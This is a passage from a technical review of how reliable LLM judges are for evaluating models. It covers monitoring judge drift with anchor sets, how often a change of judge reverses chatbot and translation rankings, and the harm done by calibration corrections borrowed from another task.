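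Having only a few labelled long answers is not much better. If 5% of the 200 labelled answers are long, each of those ten gets a weight of 12, and the whole set gives about as much precision as 27 equally weighted labels. The developer would do better to have people label more long answers.

Weights also can't correct for a difference that the developer hasn't measured. Suppose volunteers label only topics they know well, and the judge overrates long answers on those topics by 0.10. Half of the unlabelled long answers are on other topics, where the judge overrates them by 0.20. The judge's average error on all the unlabelled answers is then 0.09, but weighting by length removes only 0.06. The estimate is again 0.03 too high, even though the weighted labelled set has the right share of long answers. A doubly robust estimator that uses only length has the same problem, because both its weights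 and its predictions leave out the topic. Zou and colleagues state the required assumption that, among answers with the same measured features, whether people labelled an answer does not depend on whether it is correct.

Comparing the labelled and unlabelled sets can reveal differences in measured features. With 200 labels, it would be obvious if 30% of answers were long in one set and 60% in the other. Average judge scores of 0.73 and 0.76 would not look unusual, because they differ by only about one standard error. A developer should therefore compare lengths, topics and dates as well as scores. Even if all of these match, the sets could still differ in a feature nobody measured. Randomly choosing which items to label balances unmeasured features too.

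### Monitoring the judge over time

If the judge changes after the developer has measured its errors, the old residuals no longer apply. The human labels on old answers remain valid, so a developer who notices the change only has to run the new judge on the labelled answers and recalculate the residuals.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had two judges score the same 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries on several qualities. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the average scores by between −0.008 and +0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li calls this a silent version update, although switching from a Pro to a Flash model may be a larger change than a typical update. Giving the original judge stricter instructions changed the scores by between −0.230 and +0.025. If a developer kept using residuals computed before a shift of 0.07, a 95% interval with a standard error of 0.028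 would contain the true value about 30% of the time.

Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, and regularly scoring some of them with the current judge. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge. If a product seems to be getting worse, this helps its developer check whether the judge has become harsher instead.

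A developer who checks repeatedly whether the judge has changed needs a test designed for repeated use. If an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is rerun after every new score, each rerun is another chance for a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this common practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant answers and 67% of runs on summaries, although the judge had not changed.

Li's alternative works like ten bets that the judge has changed, one for each direction of change in each of five qualities. Each bet starts with one unit of imaginary money, which the monitor multiplies up or down after each anchor score. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair on average, so the chance that any given bet ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. The total chance of a false alarm across all ten is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues. The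 observed false-alarm rate was 3%.

With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five new answers, the monitor detected the change of judge model in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 new answers, or 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 new answers, the monitor detected the change in only 7% of runs. Stricter instructions lowered the judge's scores, which could look like a decline in the product. The monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries.

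Anchors can't reveal a change in the answers being evaluated. If the model starts writing longer answers and the judge stays the same, the anchor scores also stay the same, even though the old correction is now wrong. Detecting this error requires labels on recent answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses PPI to combine a few new human labels in each round with predicted labels. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The paper proves a limit on the probability of a false alarm. This limit holds however poor the predictions are and however the data change, provided that the labelled items in each round come from the same distribution as the rest.

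Because the monitor uses the average since deployment, it can be slow to detect a sudden decline. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 20 rounds and then jumps to 30%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average doesn't pass 15% until the seventh round after the jump, so even a monitor with perfect measurements couldn't raise an alarm before then.

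## How often judge errors shift in practice

A developer deciding whether to share labels between models would want to know how often the judge's errors differ enough to matter. For comparisons between models, the measure could be the share of model pairs in which the judge's bias differs by more than a stated amount, such as 0.05, or by enough to rank the worse model higher. For corrections, it could be how often a correction learned on one set of answers makes the scores on another set less accurate.

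The number of detectable differences in judge errors doesn't match the number of harmful ones. In Fiedler's eight comparisons, the interval for ΔJ excluded zero in two, and the interval for the difference in sensitivity or specificity excluded zero in four, but the raw scores put the wrong model ahead in five. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, one of four audits failed, but the judge still ranked that model correctly.

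### Chatbots compared by user votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a preregistered analysis of how often conclusions changed with judges in current use. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, each with a user's vote between two models' answers, and had five judges decide the same battles. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The battles covered nine models from 2025 in 33 pairings, and voters had a statistically significant favourite in 23 of them.

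| Judge | Same winner as voters | Opposite winner | No significant winner | Pairs misordered in full ranking (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the rank correlations between judges and voters. The median correlation was 0.67, though Han and Kim had predicted it would be above 0.8.

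The five judges together reversed 13 of 115 conclusions (11%). Luna made seven of those reversals, while the other four judges reversed 6 of 92 conclusions (about 7%). Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that explains its results. These rates leave out the closest contests. With about 120 votes per pairing, a model needed roughly 59% of the votes to be a significant favourite.

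Large differences in bias did not always change the winner. Voters ranked Google's two models first and fourth and Anthropic's three models last. In battles against other companies' models, Anthropic's judge, Haiku, gave Google's models a win rate 13 points higher than voters did and Anthropic's models a win rate 10 points lower. Google's judge, Flash-Lite, gave Google's models a win rate 16 points higher and Anthropic's 11 points lower. Because Haiku showed nearly the same pattern, Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google's models may have little to do with Google having made it. Both judges exaggerated the voters' preferences, probably because single votes are noisier than the judges' verdicts. Luna, by contrast, gave Anthropic's models a win rate almost 25 points higher than voters did, enough to turn many losses into wins.

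At every sample size tested, up to 100 battles, Opus failed to reproduce the voters' favourite reliably on eight of the 23 pairings, and Luna failed on 16. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles on every pairing but one.

Checking one judge against another from a different company helped only when one of them was poor. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but it left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, so comparing them did not catch the one they both got wrong.

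The votes measure what users liked, which may differ from what was correct. Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, and Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than to presentation, though they did not test this. Each battle also has only one vote, so the labels are noisy. Arena, the team behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, when twelve judges in that analysis unanimously chose a response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from the voters, so battle-by-battle figures overstate how often a judge would reverse a comparison of averages.

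### Translation systems

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* offers a way to measure how unequally a judge or metric treats the systems it scores. Using the pooled conversion from metric score to human rating described earlier, it defines for each system

expected deviation = average predicted rating − average human rating

SysDep = largest expected deviation − smallest expected deviation

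A positive deviation means the metric overrates the system. On Chinese-to-English translation, XCOMET's deviation is −0.8 for the best system and +2.0 for the worst, so its SysDep is 2.8 points on the human scale.

The data came from WMT23, the 2023 round of an annual translation competition, and covered three language pairs. On Chinese to English, GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors, had the lowest SysDep of all the metrics in the competition, at 1.58. The highest was 4.61.

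To check that these values were more than noise, the study repeatedly split one system's ratings into random halves and treated the halves as separate systems. On Chinese to English, the largest SysDep from these splits was 1.14, below every metric's real value. The check also succeeded on Hebrew to English. It failed on English to German, which had the fewest human ratings. There, random halves gave values up to 2.89, higher than GEMBA-MQM's real value of 2.57.

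A metric can also have a high SysDep simply because it is uninformative. If a metric's scores were random, the conversion would predict the same rating for every system, and SysDep would equal the range of the systems' average human ratings, which is about 4.5 points for Chinese to English. A baseline that assigned scores according to the systems' names had a SysDep of 4.53, and BLEU, an old metric based on word overlap, had 4.23.

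In the study's rankings for the three language pairs, XCOMET ordered 19 of 237 pairs of systems differently from the human raters (8%), and GEMBA-MQM did so for 13 (5%). SysDep doesn't show how often a metric picks the wrong winner, because it describes only the two systems that the metric treats most differently.

Most of these reversals involved systems with similar human averages. Where the averages were within 0.25 points of each other, GEMBA-MQM reversed 10 of 22 pairs, about what chance would produce. It reversed only 3 of the other 215. The human order of such close systems is itself uncertain, so some of the ten may not be the judge's mistakes. XCOMET reversed 12 of the close pairs and 7 of the others. In six of those seven, it overrated one of two systems built on the NLLB translation model, and it overrated both of these systems in all three language pairs. A developer comparing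 XCOMET scores would therefore have had most reason to doubt the ranking when one of the systems was built on NLLB, even if the scores were far apart.

Later rounds of the competition had a more direct source of unequal treatment, because some systems generate several translations and use an automatic metric to choose between them. This tends to raise their scores on similar metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic rankings might favour such systems and said the human ranking would replace them. The warning covers which systems are likely to benefit, but not how many comparisons would change.

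### A correct ranking with the wrong gap

Counting reversals misses comparisons where the judge picks the right winner but badly misstates the margin. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, found such a case while studying decompilers, programs that turn compiled software back into source code. Their output is hard to read, so Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote it with clearer names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a volunteer who didn't know the study's hypotheses then each rated both versions for usefulness from 1 to 5.

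| | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge rating | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |
| Judge bias | −1.70 | +0.50 | +2.20 |

The volunteer and the judge both preferred the rewritten code, but the gap between the judge's two scores was 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's. Human ratings of the rewritten code alone would not have fixed this. A developer with only those ratings might have subtracted the judge's bias on the rewritten code, 0.50, from both scores. The gap would still be 3.45, and the raw code would score 0.80, which is below the bottom of the scale.

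The evidence is thin because it comes from 20 pairs and one rater, who had no experience of analysing compiled software. When the rater scored four pairs a second time, the ratings changed by almost a point on average. However, the judge's gap was also larger for naming, structure and comments, by factors of 1.1 to 2.3, and the direction was consistent in 17 of the 20 pairs. The comparison is between a decompiler's output and one language model's revision of it, so it doesn't show how far a judge would misstate the gap between two language models.

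### Search engines and other tasks

Researchers who evaluate search engines use LLM judges to decide which documents are relevant to a query. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these judges favour search engines that themselves use a language model to rank documents. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that correlations between judge-based and human-based rankings can hide failures of this kind. The paper leaves open whether judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

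Whether a judge's errors change the ranking can also depend on which measure the developer calculates from its verdicts. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset with human labels, LLM judges marked too many documents as relevant. Their labels were still adequate for comparing systems by nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten, and by MRR, which depends on the position of the first relevant document. The labels were inadequate for comparing systems by the share of the first ten documents that were relevant or the share of all relevant documents found in the first ten. When few documents are truly relevant, a few documents wrongly marked relevant can make up much of either share.

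LLM judges do much worse at ranking models on creative work. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared judges' rankings with those of human panels on marketing ideas and found correlations typically at or below 0.35. Changing the judge often reordered the models.

Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models judge one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of incorrect feedback, which puts J at roughly 0.2. These averages don't show whether the error rates differ between the models being judged, but with a J that low, even a small difference could reverse a comparison.

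### Corrections borrowed from another task

The largest count is in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) and covers corrections learned on one task and applied to another. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 40 questions for each of eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising. Eight small judges each saw a reference answer and gave a probability that Qwen's answer was correct. For each judge and task, Afrin and Shihab learned a correction from 24 answers and applied it to each of the other seven tasks, which makes 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. The correctness labels came from answer keys, program tests and text-matching rules, with a small language model deciding some borderline cases.

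Two of the corrections adjust the log-odds of the judge's probability:

temperature scaling: corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

Platt scaling: corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

Temperature scaling makes the judge more or less confident but leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling can also raise or lower every probability, so a correction fitted on one task can apply that task's share of correct answers to the next. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope was almost zero, which gives every answer nearly the same probability. If 90% of the answers were correct on the first task and 30% on the second, such a correction would still give every answer on the second task a probability of about 0.9.

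Afrin and Shihab counted a transfer as harmful if it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). They compared the borrowed corrections with corrections learned from 16 labels on the new task, then repeated the experiment with answers from Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the share of transfers that were harmful.

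| Correction | Qwen answers, borrowed | Qwen answers, 16 own labels | Llama answers, borrowed | Llama answers, 16 own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% | 24% | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% | 8% | 5% |

The choice of correction mattered at least as much as the source of the labels. Borrowed temperature scaling did about as little harm as Platt scaling learned from the new task's own labels. The shares are imprecise because the 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight tasks. For the Qwen answers, the 95% interval is 18% to 48% for borrowed Platt scaling and 0% to 31% with 16 new labels.

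Doing better than no correction is a weak test here, because the uncorrected Brier scores averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Borrowed temperature scaling improved the average to about 0.267, and 16 labels on the new task brought it to 0.243. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making overconfident judges less certain.

Borrowed corrections tended to harm better judges more, a trend Afrin and Shihab call suggestive because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier judge. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling did harm in 55% of 224 transfers. For Claude, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling learned from 16 new labels improved the score by the same amount and never did harm.

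The difference in accuracy between the two tasks did not reliably predict the harm. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score under Platt scaling was only 0.25 for the Qwen answers and 0.09 for the Llama answers, and neither was clearly different from zero. Weighting the old labels to resemble the new task made no difference, because the questions in different tasks had almost nothing in common. In simulations, a formal test for bad transfers detected only 13% of them, even with 1,024 labels on the new task.

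None of this directly measures the harm from sharing labels between evaluated models. Afrin and Shihab corrected Qwen's scores with labels on Qwen's answers and Llama's scores with labels on Llama's answers. Their results show that the pattern recurs in a second model, but they didn't test whether labels on one model's answers can correct the other's scores. The Brier score also measures errors on individual answers, so a correction can improve it and still leave a model's average score wrong.

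### Why the counts cannot be combined

The table puts the main counts side by side.

| Study | What was compared | Judge | Labels | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim | 9 chatbots, 23 pairings | 5 LLM judges | User votes | Winner reversed in 1 to 7 of 23, depending on judge |
| *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* | 12 to 15 translation systems in each of 3 language pairs | GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4) | Expert ratings | Order reversed in 13 of 237 |
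| Fiedler | 2 small models, 4 subjects | 2 LLM judges | Answer key | Winner reversed in 5 of 8 |
| *Causal Judge Evaluation* | 4 variants of Llama models | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 scores | Audit failed in 1 of 4 |
| Afrin and Shihab | 8 tasks, 2 small models tested separately | 8 small LLM judges | Keys, tests and rules | Borrowed Platt scaling harmful in 34% and 24% of 448 |
| Asjad | Raw and rewritten code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One volunteer | Order correct, gap 2.8 times too large |

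An average of these shares would have no clear meaning, even among the three studies that count reversals, because each share depends on which models the researchers chose. Two of Fiedler's five reversals came from mathematics, where the models were only 0.003 apart. None of Han and Kim's 23 pairings is that close. The translation study includes every pair, from near ties to systems ten points apart.

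The choice of systems can even change which judge looks better. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), the translation metric CometKiwi XXL consistently beat a version of MetricX, another metric, on the usual set of systems, but lost to it on a set that balanced accurate meaning and fluent writing more fairly. Agreement between judges can also depend on the task. Zhu and colleagues found three different winners on MT-Bench depending on the judge, but on a second benchmark, MindEval, four of five judges produced the same ranking.

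Small samples leave each share very uncertain. One reversal in 23 pairings is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 22%, even if the pairings are treated as independent. In fact, each model appears in several pairings, so a judge that overrates one model can reverse all its close contests at once. Small studies can also miss real biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared judges with people on six models and had too little data to determine whether the judges favoured their own answers.

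Some of the labels are substitutes for human verdicts, so they can make a judge look better or worse than it is. The translation results come from a 2023 GPT-4 judge, and newer judges may do better or worse on newer systems.

None of the studies described here took a representative sample of the comparisons that developers make. A survey would need roughly 140 independent comparisons to estimate a reversal rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, each with enough human labels to establish the right winner. The public data that Han and Kim used contain 146 pairings with at least 100 usable votes each, and running their five judges cost about $157. A much larger count of reversals on chatbot preferences is therefore affordable, although these pairings also share models, so they aren't fully independent, and 100 votes can't settle a close contest. For correctness, safety or expert work,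 the human labels would be the main expense.
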